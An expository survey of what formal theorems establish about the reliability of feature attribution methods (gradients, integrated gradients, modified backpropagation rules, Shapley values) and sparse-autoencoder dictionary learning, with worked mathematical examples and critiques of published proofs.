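# What formal theorems establish about when feature attribution and dictionary methods can be trusted

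## What attribution and dictionary methods compute, and what trusting them means

Feature attribution and dictionary learning are two families of methods for interpreting neural networks. A feature attribution method scores each part of one input to a trained network (a pixel, a table column, a word fragment) for how much it contributed to one output. A dictionary method takes a vector of numbers that the network computes between input and output, and tries to split it into a few meaningful pieces. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) lists clinical trials, intensive-care alerts and cancer diagnosis as areas where people already use attribution scores. The main dictionary method, the sparse autoencoder, is a standard tool in research on large language models.

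Both kinds of output are hard to check by eye. If an attribution map for an X-ray classifier highlights a watermark in the corner, the classifier may really depend on the watermark, or the map may be wrong. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, found that no empirical test they could think of separated a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method, so they turned to axioms and proofs. Dictionary methods have a similar problem, because nobody has a list of the features a real network uses. Proofs can help only once it is clear what each method computes and what its user hopes to learn.

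### Three ways to score an input

We treat the model as a function f that takes an input x with d entries, x₁, x₂ and so on, and returns a single number, such as the score of one class or the predicted probability of a loan default. Each entry is an input feature. An attribution is a list of scores, one per input feature.

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ at x. The score of feature i is the rate at which the output changes when xᵢ changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. This score depends only on how f behaves very close to x.

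Blame usually implies a comparison, though. Someone who says that a low income caused a loan refusal has in mind some other income with which the loan would have gone through. Sundararajan and colleagues build this into the definition with a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features: an all-black image, say, or a vector of zeros in place of a word. Their method, integrated gradients (IG), follows the straight line from x′ to x and adds up the gradient on the way:

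IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum, which they report takes 20 to 300 calls to the network.

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. For a model, the players are the input features, and the payoff requires a rule for what the model outputs when only some of the features are known. That rule is the value function, v. The plainest choice sets the unknown features to their baseline values, so that v(S) is the output when the features in the set S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The Shapley value of feature i is then

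φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The weights look arbitrary, but Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give them a simple reading. Put the features in a random order, switch them from baseline to actual value one at a time, and note how far the output moves when feature i has its turn. The Shapley value is the average of that movement over all orders. SHAP, probably the best-known attribution method, applies Shapley values to model predictions.

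The three methods give different attributions even for a function as simple as f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂². In this example, we explain the output at (1, 1) relative to a baseline of (0, 0), and the output rises from 0 to 1.

The partial derivatives are x₂² and 2x₁x₂, so the gradient at the input is (1, 2). For IG, the points on the line from the baseline are (α, α), where the derivatives are α² and 2α². Their integrals are 1/3 and 2/3, so IG gives (1/3, 2/3). Shapley averages over the two orders in which the variables can switch. The output stays at 0 until both have switched, so the second variable is credited with the whole rise. Each variable is second in one of the two orders, so Shapley gives (1/2, 1/2).

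All three pairs are calculated correctly. The pair (1, 2) describes small changes from (1, 1), where raising x₂ by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.02. The pair (1/3, 2/3) divides up the rise in output on the assumption that both features grow together from zero. The pair (1/2, 1/2) is right if the features are switches, either fully off or fully on. The Shapley calculation uses f only at those on/off combinations, (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), where x₁x₂² and x₁x₂ have the same values, so the exponent does not affect the scores. Sundararajan and Najmi generalize this by treating the mixtures of baseline and input as the corners of a cube with one dimension per feature. IG runs along the cube's diagonal, and the Shapley value averages over routes along its edges.

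The attributions depend on the baseline as much as on the method. If the baseline moves to (1, 0), both IG and Shapley give (0, 1), because x₁ then equals its baseline value. If it moves to (0, 1), both give (1, 0). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) works through a similar case with x₁x₂ under the heading "disagreement without error".

One of two properties that come up often in the theorems is completeness, which means the scores sum to the output minus the output at the baseline. In the example, 1/3 + 2/3 and 1/2 + 1/2 both equal the output's rise of 1, but the gradient's scores, 1 + 2, sum to 3. Some methods compare the input with a distribution of inputs, often the training data, instead of a single baseline. For these methods, completeness means the scores sum to the output minus the average output over that distribution.

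Bilodeau and colleagues call an attribution method linear if, whenever a model is a sum of one-feature functions, such as x₁³ + 5x₂, each feature's score is the score its own function would get alone. Sundararajan and colleagues use the word for a broader requirement, that the scores for any weighted sum of two models be the same weighted sum of the two models' scores. From here on, "linear" has the narrower meaning unless stated otherwise. IG and the usual form of SHAP are both complete and linear. The gradient is linear but not complete.

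### Features inside the network

A single pixel or word fragment is often too small a unit to use in an explanation. For example, being in French is a property of a text as a whole. Dictionary methods search the network's activations for units that correspond to these broader properties. An activation h is the vector of m numbers that the network computes at some layer for a given input.

The search rests on an assumption, the linear representation hypothesis. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write it as

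h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + … + ρₙ(x)wₙ

Each ρⱼ measures some property of the input ("is written in French", "mentions a dog"), and each wⱼ is a fixed direction in the space of activations. These directions, called atoms, are the columns of a matrix called the dictionary. The list of coefficients ρⱼ is a sparse code, because most properties are absent from any one input. The hypothesis may hold only in part. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work on features with a more complicated geometry than a single direction.

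If there are no more features than dimensions, all the atoms can be at right angles to each other, and each feature can be read off by projection. In superposition, there are more features than dimensions (n > m), so some atoms must overlap, and a reading of one feature picks up interference from others. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that this happens in small trained networks, but also said that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

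Shi and colleagues give the smallest example of recovering more features than there are dimensions, with two features in one dimension. Let a and b each be 0 or 1, and store the single number h = a − b. Then h is positive when only a is on and negative when only b is on. Recovery fails only when both are on, because h is then 0, as it is when both are off. If each feature is on independently for 1% of inputs, both are on for one in 10,000 inputs. A decoder that treats positive and negative values separately then explains about 99% of the variance of each feature. The best linear decoder explains half, however rare the features are.

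Recovering a unique code therefore depends mainly on sparsity and fails without it. Ivanitskiy and colleagues represent red, green and blue by three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A dark red with a third of a unit of red and no green or blue maps to the same point as a salmon with one unit of red and two thirds each of green and blue, so no decoder can tell them apart. If at most two of the colours are ever present, each point corresponds to only one mixture. Similar conditions determine when codes in larger dictionaries are unique.

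In a real network the atoms are unknown as well. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that tries to learn them from a large collection of activations. It consists of an encoder matrix E, a sparsifying activation σ and a decoder matrix D:

z = σ(Eh),  ĥ = Dz

The code z usually has many more entries than h, and most of them are zero for any one activation. The entries of z are the learned features, or latents, and the columns of D are the learned atoms. Training adjusts E and D to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² between h and the rebuilt activation ĥ. Practical versions add bias terms. For instance, the SAE in *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) subtracts a learned vector from h before encoding and adds it back after decoding.

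Two sparsifiers matter for the theory. ReLU replaces negative entries with zero. This alone does not make codes very sparse, so the training loss also includes an L1 penalty, a constant λ times the sum of the entries of z. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes how this penalty pulls the surviving entries towards zero, which makes latents too small. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero, which controls sparsity directly and makes the penalty unnecessary.

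Suppose an SAE trained on the three colours has already learned the right arrows and uses them in both its encoder and decoder. Pure red has inner products 1, −1/2 and −1/2 with the three arrows, which ReLU turns into the correct code, (1, 0, 0). One unit of red plus one of green has inner products 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so both ReLU and TopK with k = 2 give the code (1/2, 1/2, 0). The SAE finds the right latents but at half their true size, even though its dictionary is perfect.

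An SAE can also reconstruct activations perfectly with a useless dictionary. Suppose a ReLU SAE has two latents for every coordinate of h, one for the positive part and one for the negative part. With no penalty in the loss, it rebuilds every activation exactly but has learned nothing about the data. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows that a less artificial version of this problem remains under idealised conditions. The paper assumes that the activations are linear combinations of sparse features, which it treats as the ground truth, and shows that some SAEs with zero reconstruction loss recover none of these features.

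### What trust can mean

"Can these methods be trusted?" bundles together at least five questions, and a proof that settles one of them often leaves the others open.

One question is whether a score is the only one that meets certain axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves this for integrated gradients (IG) under several lists of axioms, after other researchers had found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Sundararajan and Najmi do the same for the Shapley value with a fixed baseline. IG and Shapley give different attributions for x₁x₂², so uniqueness cannot settle which to use. The choice then depends on the axioms, so these theorems help mainly people who have a reason to want those axioms.

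Most users care more about the model's behaviour. They have an end-task, a concrete question such as whether a higher credit score would improve an applicant's chances or whether a classifier depends on a watermark. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had no effect. That inference is not generally safe. For example, the one-feature model f(t) = t − t² outputs 0 at both the input 1 and the baseline 0, so every complete method must give the feature a score of 0, even though the slope at the input is −1. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues extends this kind of failure to all complete and linear methods on rich enough classes of models.

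Dictionary methods also raise the question of recovery, which is whether the learned features correspond to something that exists. The question mostly doesn't arise for attribution, because its features are given in advance. Theorems about recovery assume that ground-truth features generated the activations, and then establish whether the data or the training procedure determines them. Recovering the features would still not show that the network uses them. Shi and colleagues separate six levels of claim about a feature, and put reading its value, identifying its direction and showing its causal role on different levels. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, makes the related point that a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, can track a concept that plays no part in the model's computation.

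Stability is easier to test. Nearly identical inputs should get nearly identical scores, and an SAE retrained from a different random start should find the same latents. Sarpong and Commey state one form of this for attributions as a Lipschitz condition, which requires that the scores change by at most a constant L times the change in the input. Instability is a bad sign because the explanation has changed while the thing it explains has changed little or not at all. But stability alone is easy to achieve, since a method that gives every input the same scores is perfectly stable.

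Computation can also introduce error. The Shapley formula requires the model's output for all 2ᵈ sets of features, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so software approximates the result by sampling random orders of the features. An SAE computes its code in a single encoder pass, without searching for the best code for each activation, which can cause errors like the halved red and green. A bound on such errors limits how far the computed number can be from its definition, but doesn't establish that the definition suits the task.

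### What different theorems license

Theorems also differ in how many cases they cover, and it is easy to read too much into one. For example, one rule for interpreting scores is that a positive score means raising the feature would raise the output. The family of models f(t) = t − at², a variant of one that Bilodeau and colleagues analyse, is enough to test this rule, again with input 1 and baseline 0. Every complete method gives the feature the score 1 − a, while the slope at the input is 1 − 2a. When a is between 1/2 and 1, the score is positive but the slope is negative, so the rule fails.

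An existence theorem asserts that at least one case of some kind exists. Here a = 0.75 is such a case, with a score of 0.25 and a slope of −0.5. It refutes the rule as a general law but doesn't show how often the rule fails. Existence theorems can also establish positive results, with the same limitation. Tang and colleagues construct SAE weights that recover the ground-truth features with a small loss when the atoms barely overlap, but this doesn't mean that training will find such weights.

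A worst-case theorem covers every member of a class. For every a below 1/2, score and slope are both positive, so anyone who knows that their model belongs to this class can use the rule without knowing anything else about the model. The hard part is knowing that it belongs. A single model on which the method fails is enough to rule out a guarantee for the whole class, so "the method fails in the worst case" means that belonging to the class does not ensure that the method works. The method may still work on a particular model, but showing that requires some further fact about the model.

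An average-case theorem puts a probability distribution over the models or the inputs. If a is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2, the rule fails for a quarter of the models, but if the range is 0 to 10, it fails for a twentieth. The result depends on how well the distribution matches the models being explained, and a network produced by a particular training run is not a draw from any distribution that a theorist has written down.

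The gap between average and worst case can be large even when the distribution is reasonable. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study how many features can be active at once before a simple ReLU decoder misidentifies them. For random sets of features and a well-spread dictionary, the limit is on the order of m/log n. For a guarantee that covers every possible set, it falls to the order of √m, even if the dictionary's atoms are spread as evenly as possible. With m = 10,000 dimensions and n = 1,000,000 features, and ignoring constants, that is roughly 700 active features against 100. The larger figure is enough for describing typical inputs, but a researcher worried about a rare, unlucky combination of features can rely only on the smaller one.

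## What gradients and integrated gradients are guaranteed to show

The plain gradient is guaranteed to work for one narrow task, which is testing whether a model's output is sensitive to small changes in feature j. Bilodeau and colleagues fix a distance δ and a tolerance ε. They call a model insensitive if moving xⱼ by up to δ changes the output by at most δε/2, and sensitive if some such move changes it by more than δε. Their Proposition 3.5 states that, when δ is small enough, a test based only on the gradient always distinguishes the two kinds of model.

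The proof uses little more than the definition of a derivative. When xⱼ changes by a small amount α, the output changes by α · ∂f/∂xⱼ, plus an error that shrinks faster than α. If δ is small enough to keep this error below δε/4, the absolute value of the partial derivative is at most 3ε/4 for an insensitive model and larger for a sensitive one, so a threshold at 3ε/4 separates them.

The proposition is stated too strongly. As worded, one δ works for a whole class of models, but the proof chooses δ after fixing the model. No single δ works for a class as broad as all differentiable functions. For example, Kt² has slope 0 at t = 0, just like a constant function, but for any given δ, a large enough K makes it change by more than δε within a distance δ of 0. The proposition does hold for a class of models with bounded curvature. If the second derivative in feature j never exceeds M in absolute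 value, the error is at most Mδ²/2, and any δ up to ε/(2M) works. With M = 10 and ε = 0.1, that covers changes of up to 0.005.

Around a given input, a ReLU network is exactly linear up to the nearest kink, so its gradient correctly predicts the effect of any change that stops short of the kink but can be badly wrong about larger ones. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which is the same function as min(x, 1). At x = 2 the gradient is 0, and no change smaller than 1 affects the output, but lowering x to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients (IG) with a baseline of 0 gives x a score of 1, equal to that drop. The slope is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so the average slope is 1/2, which IG multiplies by the distance of 2.

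The score of 1 would be misleading about the effect of small changes at x = 2, as the gradient would be about the effect of removing x. On rich classes of models, IG does no better than guessing on the local task that the gradient solves.

### What gradients leave open

A gradient can be computed correctly but for the wrong function. A classifier usually computes one number per class, called a logit, and converts the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities with the softmax function, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Much work on attribution explains the logit of the chosen class. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that the classifier's probabilities do not determine the gradient of that logit. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies each exponential by exp(g(x)), which cancels in the fraction,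 so the probabilities stay the same. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of g, and g can be any differentiable function.

Suppose two classes have logits 2x₁ and 0. The probability of the first class depends only on x₁, and the gradient of its logit is (2, 0). Adding 5x₂ to both logits doesn't change the probabilities, but it changes the gradient to (2, 5), which makes x₂ look like the more important feature. Integrated gradients for the first logit, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), also change from (2, 0) to (2, 5). Both methods are right about the new logit, which does depend on x₂, but it is a mistake to read them as explanations of the classification.

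Gradients of the probabilities don't have this problem. The derivative of pᵢ is pᵢ times the difference between the derivative of zᵢ and the probability-weighted average of all the logits' derivatives, so g cancels. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two training runs could produce models with the same outputs and the same probability gradients around an input, but very different logit gradients. But probabilities flatten out when the model is confident. In the two-class example, at a probability of 0.999, the derivative with respect to x₁ is only about 0.002. The difference between the two logits avoids both problems. It equals log(p₁/p₂), so the probabilities determine it, and its gradient is (2, 0) with or without the extra term.

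Even so, the logit gradients of trained image classifiers often trace the object in the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this happens because a classifier contains an implicit model of what images of each class look like, with the logits acting as unnormalised log-probabilities of the image itself. To test this, they trained classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra loss term that pulls the implicit model towards the real distribution of images. The gradients became more structured and more useful as explanations, though accuracy fell from 78% to 72%. Pulling the implicit model away from the real distribution made the gradients less structured and less useful. So a sharp, recognisable gradient map may show what the network has learned about images rather than how it tells the classes apart.

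The same problem affects a common test of attribution maps, which deletes the lowest-scoring pixels and checks that the output barely changes. Srinivas and Fleuret show that if the output is a logit, the test compares how likely the original and altered images are under the implicit model. They recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead.

More generally, a model's behaviour on a dataset does not fix its gradients in directions that lead away from the data.

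Gradients can also highlight parts of an image that contain no evidence. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) studies this with BlockMNIST, a dataset where each image has two blocks and only one carries the signal for the class. Gradients of standard models often highlighted the top block of an image whose signal was in the bottom block, because other images in the dataset had their signal at the top. The paper calls this feature leakage and proves that it occurs on a simplified version of the dataset, for networks with one hidden layer in the limit of infinite width.

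A linear model shows how this can happen. Let t and b be the strength of the signal in the top and bottom blocks, and let the model compute t + b. Its gradient is (1, 1) for every image, including those with no signal in the bottom block. This does not conflict with Proposition 3.5, since adding a signal to the empty block would change the output. The gradient fails only to show where the evidence in a particular image lies.

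### Backpropagation rules that ignore the later layers

Backpropagation computes gradients by starting from the chosen output and working back through the layers, multiplying by each layer's weights and blocking the signal at every ReLU that was off. The resulting gradient maps for images tend to be noisy, so researchers changed the backpropagation rules to get cleaner ones. Guided backpropagation, for example, also blocks every negative signal on the way back.

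Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that guided backpropagation, which gives cleaner maps than the plain gradient, can approximately return the input image, whichever class it is supposed to explain. Their theorem covers a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected output layer, with random Gaussian weights and a large number of filters. The plain gradient returns random noise, which is the correct result for a network with random weights.

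For a single patch y of the image, each filter w that responds to the patch (w · y > 0) adds a multiple of itself to the map, and the multiple is the weight that connects the filter to the output. Random filters that respond to y point along y on average. In guided backpropagation the multiples are never negative, so the sum approaches a multiple of y, and the patches together reconstruct the image. In the plain gradient the multiples are as often negative as positive, so y cancels out. Nie and colleagues estimate that at most about a thousand filters, each covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, are needed to bring the error below 0.1.

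They extend the argument to deeper random networks, but the theorem doesn't carry over directly to trained networks, because training changes the distribution of the weights. The evidence there is experimental. In VGG-16, a standard image classifier, they found that guided backpropagation gave almost the same map for every class they tried, while the plain gradient changed a great deal between classes.

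Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a different mechanism in another group of rules. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of methods that pass a relevance score backwards through the network. In one popular version, each neuron divides its score among the neurons below it in proportion to their positive contributions. The backward pass then multiplies a vector by a chain of non-negative matrices, one per layer.

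They proved that an infinite product of such matrices converges to a rank-1 matrix if the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. A rank-1 matrix sends every vector to a multiple of the same vector, so the later layers can affect only the scale and sign of the map. Software rescales the map for display, which leaves at most the sign.

The proof is geometric. The columns of the first matrix span a cone. Multiplying by the next matrix replaces each column with a non-negative mixture of the old columns, so the new columns stay inside the cone. The conditions ensure that the cone shrinks to a single ray as more matrices are multiplied.

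Suppose every layer uses the matrix with rows (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3), and two classes start from the signals (1, 0) and (0, 1). After one layer, the signals are (0.67, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.67). After five, they are (0.502, 0.498) and (0.498, 0.502), so the two explanations are practically the same. Negative entries can prevent this convergence. For instance, a rotation matrix keeps the two signals at right angles through any number of layers. Ordinary gradients mix positive and negative weights, and Sixt and colleagues report that these gradients do not converge.

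Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. Sixt and colleagues sent pairs of random signals back through VGG-16 and ResNet-50, another standard classifier. With most of the modified rules, the two signals had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 (1 means the same direction) at the first layers. The exceptions included DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When the researchers removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too, as the theory predicts.

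Maps with this limitation still have some uses. Sixt and colleagues mention brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where local low-level features may be all that a map needs to show. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that such maps represent the input information a network uses, rather than scores of the inputs. But a map that stays the same when the class changes can't explain why the network predicted one class over another.

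### Completeness and the axioms of integrated gradients

IG uses unmodified gradients, so it avoids both failures. Its main guarantee, completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let h(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at the point a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the input. By the chain rule,

h′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives h(1) − h(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). Integrating the right side gives the sum of the IG scores. In practice, comparing the two totals checks the numerical integration, since any gap between them is computational error.

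Completeness holds if f is continuously differentiable. Sundararajan and colleagues state it for every function that is differentiable almost everywhere, which is slightly too broad. The points where a function has no derivative can have zero volume and still include the entire line from baseline to input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The two variables are equal all along the line, so the partial derivatives don't exist anywhere on it and IG is undefined.

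Completeness is one of six axioms in the case for IG:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature's score is not zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.
- Completeness: the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- Linearity, in the broad sense: the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their scores.
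- Dummy: a feature that the function ignores gets a score of zero.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

The gradient violates sensitivity. For example, the gradient of min(x, 1) is zero at x = 2, even though the output there differs from the output at x = 0. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, DeepLIFT and LRP violate implementation invariance because they replace derivatives with finite differences, which do not generally obey the chain rule. These methods can therefore give different explanations for two networks that agree on every input.

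### The gap in the uniqueness proof

Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that IG is in a sense the only choice. They claimed that completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance are satisfied together only by path methods, which add up the gradient along a path, straight or not, from the baseline to the input. They also claimed that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

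For the first claim, they relied on a 2004 theorem by Friedman about dividing a project's cost among its participants. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found that the theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that higher demand never lowers the cost and that nobody pays a negative share. A neural network's output can fall as well as rise, so its attributions must be allowed to be negative, which makes room for methods that Friedman's theorem excludes.

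The four axioms allow a method to give a feature a negative score even when its value is above the baseline and raising it never lowers the output. Suppose the function is x₁x₂ on inputs between 0 and 1, the input is (1/2, 1), and the baseline is (0, 0). The method follows a path that overshoots the input, going from (0, 0) to (1, 0), up to (1, 1), then back to (1/2, 1). On the first leg, x₁ rises while x₂ is 0, so the output doesn't change. On the second, x₂ rises from 0 to 1 while x₁ is 1, which adds 1 to x₂'s score. On the third, x₁ falls by 1/2 while x₂ is 1, which adds −1/2 to x₁'s score. The final scores, (−1/2, 1), add up to the output of 1/2, and the method also satisfies the other three axioms.

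Paths that never turn back cannot produce this result, and neither can averages of them. Friedman's theorem covers only these averages, so the claim fails if overshooting paths are allowed.

To rule them out, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no score be negative if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values. They prove that a method satisfies this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy if and only if it is an average over paths that never turn back. A smooth model on a bounded region has a steepest downward slope, so the proof adds a linear function steep enough to make the model non-decreasing. Friedman's theorem then applies to the sum, and linearity allows the added function to be subtracted. They extend the result to ReLU networks, as long as the paths don't run along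 the kinks. They left open whether the original axioms alone still force some kind of average over paths, including paths that overshoot.

The second claim, about symmetry, also has a gap. Lundstrom and colleagues credit Lerma and Lucas (2021) with showing that other paths preserve symmetry and are easy to construct. With two features, the axiom applies only when the input's two coordinates are equal and the baseline's two coordinates are equal. A method can therefore satisfy it by using the straight line in those cases and any curve in all others.

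Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close this gap by also requiring that scores stay the same when units change, such as from metres to feet. Among methods that use a single path that never turns back, only IG satisfies both this requirement and symmetry. If a baseline and input differ in every feature, rescaling and shifting each feature can turn them into (0, …, 0) and (1, …, 1). The symmetry axiom applies to these points and forces the path onto the diagonal, which becomes the straight line from the baseline to the input in the original units.

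The restriction to a single path matters because the Shapley value, which averages over many paths, satisfies the same axioms. Someone who chooses IG over Shapley therefore still needs a reason to prefer a single path.

### How far attributions can differ from gradient times input

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) examines how much methods that satisfy the main axioms can differ in their answers. It compares them all with a simple reference, the gradient multiplied by the input's distance from the baseline. When the baseline is zero, this reference is the older method called gradient times input.

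Their result covers attributions that satisfy completeness, broad linearity and dummy (which they call sensitivity). For a twice-differentiable model,

φ(x, f) = ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x′) + φ(x, R)

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and R is what remains of f after subtracting its linear approximation at x. The proof splits f into a constant, a linear part and R. Completeness and dummy leave no freedom for a function of one feature, which must get the whole change in its output. The constant therefore contributes nothing, the linear part contributes the first term, and linearity adds up the pieces.

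Taimeskhanov and Garreau bound the second term, the remainder, by assuming that all features lie between 0 and 1 and that the attribution is Lipschitz in the model. The Lipschitz condition means that if two models' outputs differ by at most ε everywhere, their attributions differ by at most Lε. The remainder then has length at most LdM/2, where d is the number of features and M is the model's greatest curvature (the largest operator norm of its matrix of second derivatives). For a linear model, M is 0, so every method that meets the conditions gives the same attribution.

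For x₁x₂², with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the first term is (1, 2). The Shapley scores are (1/2, 1/2), so the remainder is (−1/2, −3/2), with length about 1.6. M is about 3.24 and L is 2 for the Shapley value, so the bound is about 6.5. The remainder is within this bound, but the bound is so much larger than the scores that it barely constrains them.

IG doesn't meet the Lipschitz condition, because a tiny ripple in the output can have a steep slope. The function 0.001 · sin(1,000,000 · (x₁ − x₂)) never exceeds 0.001 in size, but between (0, 0) and (1, 1) its IG scores are 1,000 and −1,000. The formula for φ still holds for IG, and it follows directly from the definition of IG that the remainder has length at most M√d/2 on the same range of inputs. In the example, this bound is about 2.3 and the true length is about 1.5.

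The theorem's bound depends on the second derivative, which is undefined at the kinks of a ReLU network. Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose smoothing the network slightly and applying the theorem to the smoothed version. But rounding the corner of min(x, 1) over a width w gives a second derivative of about 1/w, so the bound grows without limit as w shrinks. This is unavoidable, since at x = 2 gradient times input is 0 and the IG score is 1. The theorem therefore explains why methods agree on nearly linear models, but it allows large disagreements elsewhere. Disagreement is common in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods, not all of which satisfy these axioms, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

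Kinks also make IG sensitive to small changes in the input. With baseline (0, 0), the function max(x₁, x₂) gets scores of (1, 0) at the input (1, 0.999) and (0, 1) at (0.999, 1). The output is 1 both times, but all the credit moves to the other feature. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the gradient changes gradually. If no partial derivative exceeds B in absolute value and the gradient is Lipschitz with constant K, then feature i's score is Lipschitz with constant at most B + wK/2, where w is the width of the feature's range.

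Using such a bound requires knowing its constants. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) note in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* that these are generally intractable for deep networks. They propose a variant of IG that follows the path in small steps and divides each step's change in output among the features, using a softmax of their squared gradients. A temperature setting controls how evenly the change is divided. Higher temperatures give more stable scores, and in their experiments stability improved by up to four orders of magnitude over IG.

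Softmax weighting violates the dummy axiom, because a softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. If x₁ rises from 0 to 1 and the temperature is 3, which Myana and colleagues found effective, the scores are about 0.58 for x₁ and 0.42 for x₂. The scores still add up to the change in output, but the axiom requires x₂ to score zero because it has no effect.

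### The choice of baseline

All these theorems about IG take the baseline as given, but the scores can depend heavily on it. In the earlier example of x₁x₂² at the input (1, 1), moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the IG scores from (1/3, 2/3) to (0, 1), although the model, the input and the output at the baseline stay the same.

IG gives a score of 0 to any feature that equals its baseline value, because its formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. With an all-black baseline, every black pixel therefore scores 0, which Lundstrom and colleagues observe is a problem if the picture shows a blackbird.

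A baseline of zeros isn't neutral either, because what zero represents depends on how the input is encoded. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that classify handwritten digits identically, one using pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other using values from −1 to 0. Zero is black for the first network and white for the second, so IG with a zero baseline gives them different attributions. The attributions match when both networks use a black image as the baseline. This doesn't contradict implementation invariance, because the two networks compute different functions of their numerical inputs.

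Some researchers average over several baselines instead of choosing one. In the example, averaging the attributions for baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0) gives (1/6, 5/6). This attribution is complete relative to the average output at the two baselines, but the scores now depend on which baselines are included and how they are weighted. In experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, a baseline with every feature at its minimum generally worked better than an all-zero baseline, though both often did little better than guessing. They conclude that, without strong additional knowledge of the data and the model, a user cannot tell in advance which baseline suits the task.

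## What makes Shapley values unique, and how accurately they can be computed

Shapley values have a more general version of the baseline problem, because setting unknown features to a baseline is only one way to choose the value function v. Once v is chosen, a theorem by Lloyd Shapley determines every score, but computing the scores is a separate difficulty.

### The axioms and the proof

The theorem is about cooperative games. A game gives each set S of players a value v(S), with v(∅) = 0 for the empty set, and a solution divides the value of the full set among the players. With features as the players, subtracting v(∅) from every value makes the empty set worth 0. Exactly one solution satisfies these four axioms, the counterparts for games of axioms already given for integrated gradients:

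- Completeness: the scores add up to the value of the full set.
- Symmetry: two players get the same score if each adds the same amount to every set that contains neither of them.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any set gets a score of zero.
- Additivity: a player's score in the sum of two games is the sum of the player's scores in each.

The usual proof breaks a game into multiples of simple games called unanimity games. The unanimity game of a set T gives a value of 1 to every set that contains all of T and 0 to every other set. In this game multiplied by a number c, players outside T add nothing, so the dummy axiom gives them zero. Players in T are interchangeable, so symmetry and completeness give them c/|T| each.

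Every game is a sum of such pieces, with one multiplier c for each set T. A single player's multiplier is the player's value alone. A pair's multiplier is the pair's value minus the values of its two members, v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}), and larger sets follow the same pattern. By additivity, a player's score is the sum of c/|T| over all the sets T that include the player. The axioms therefore allow only one answer, and the Shapley formula satisfies all four.

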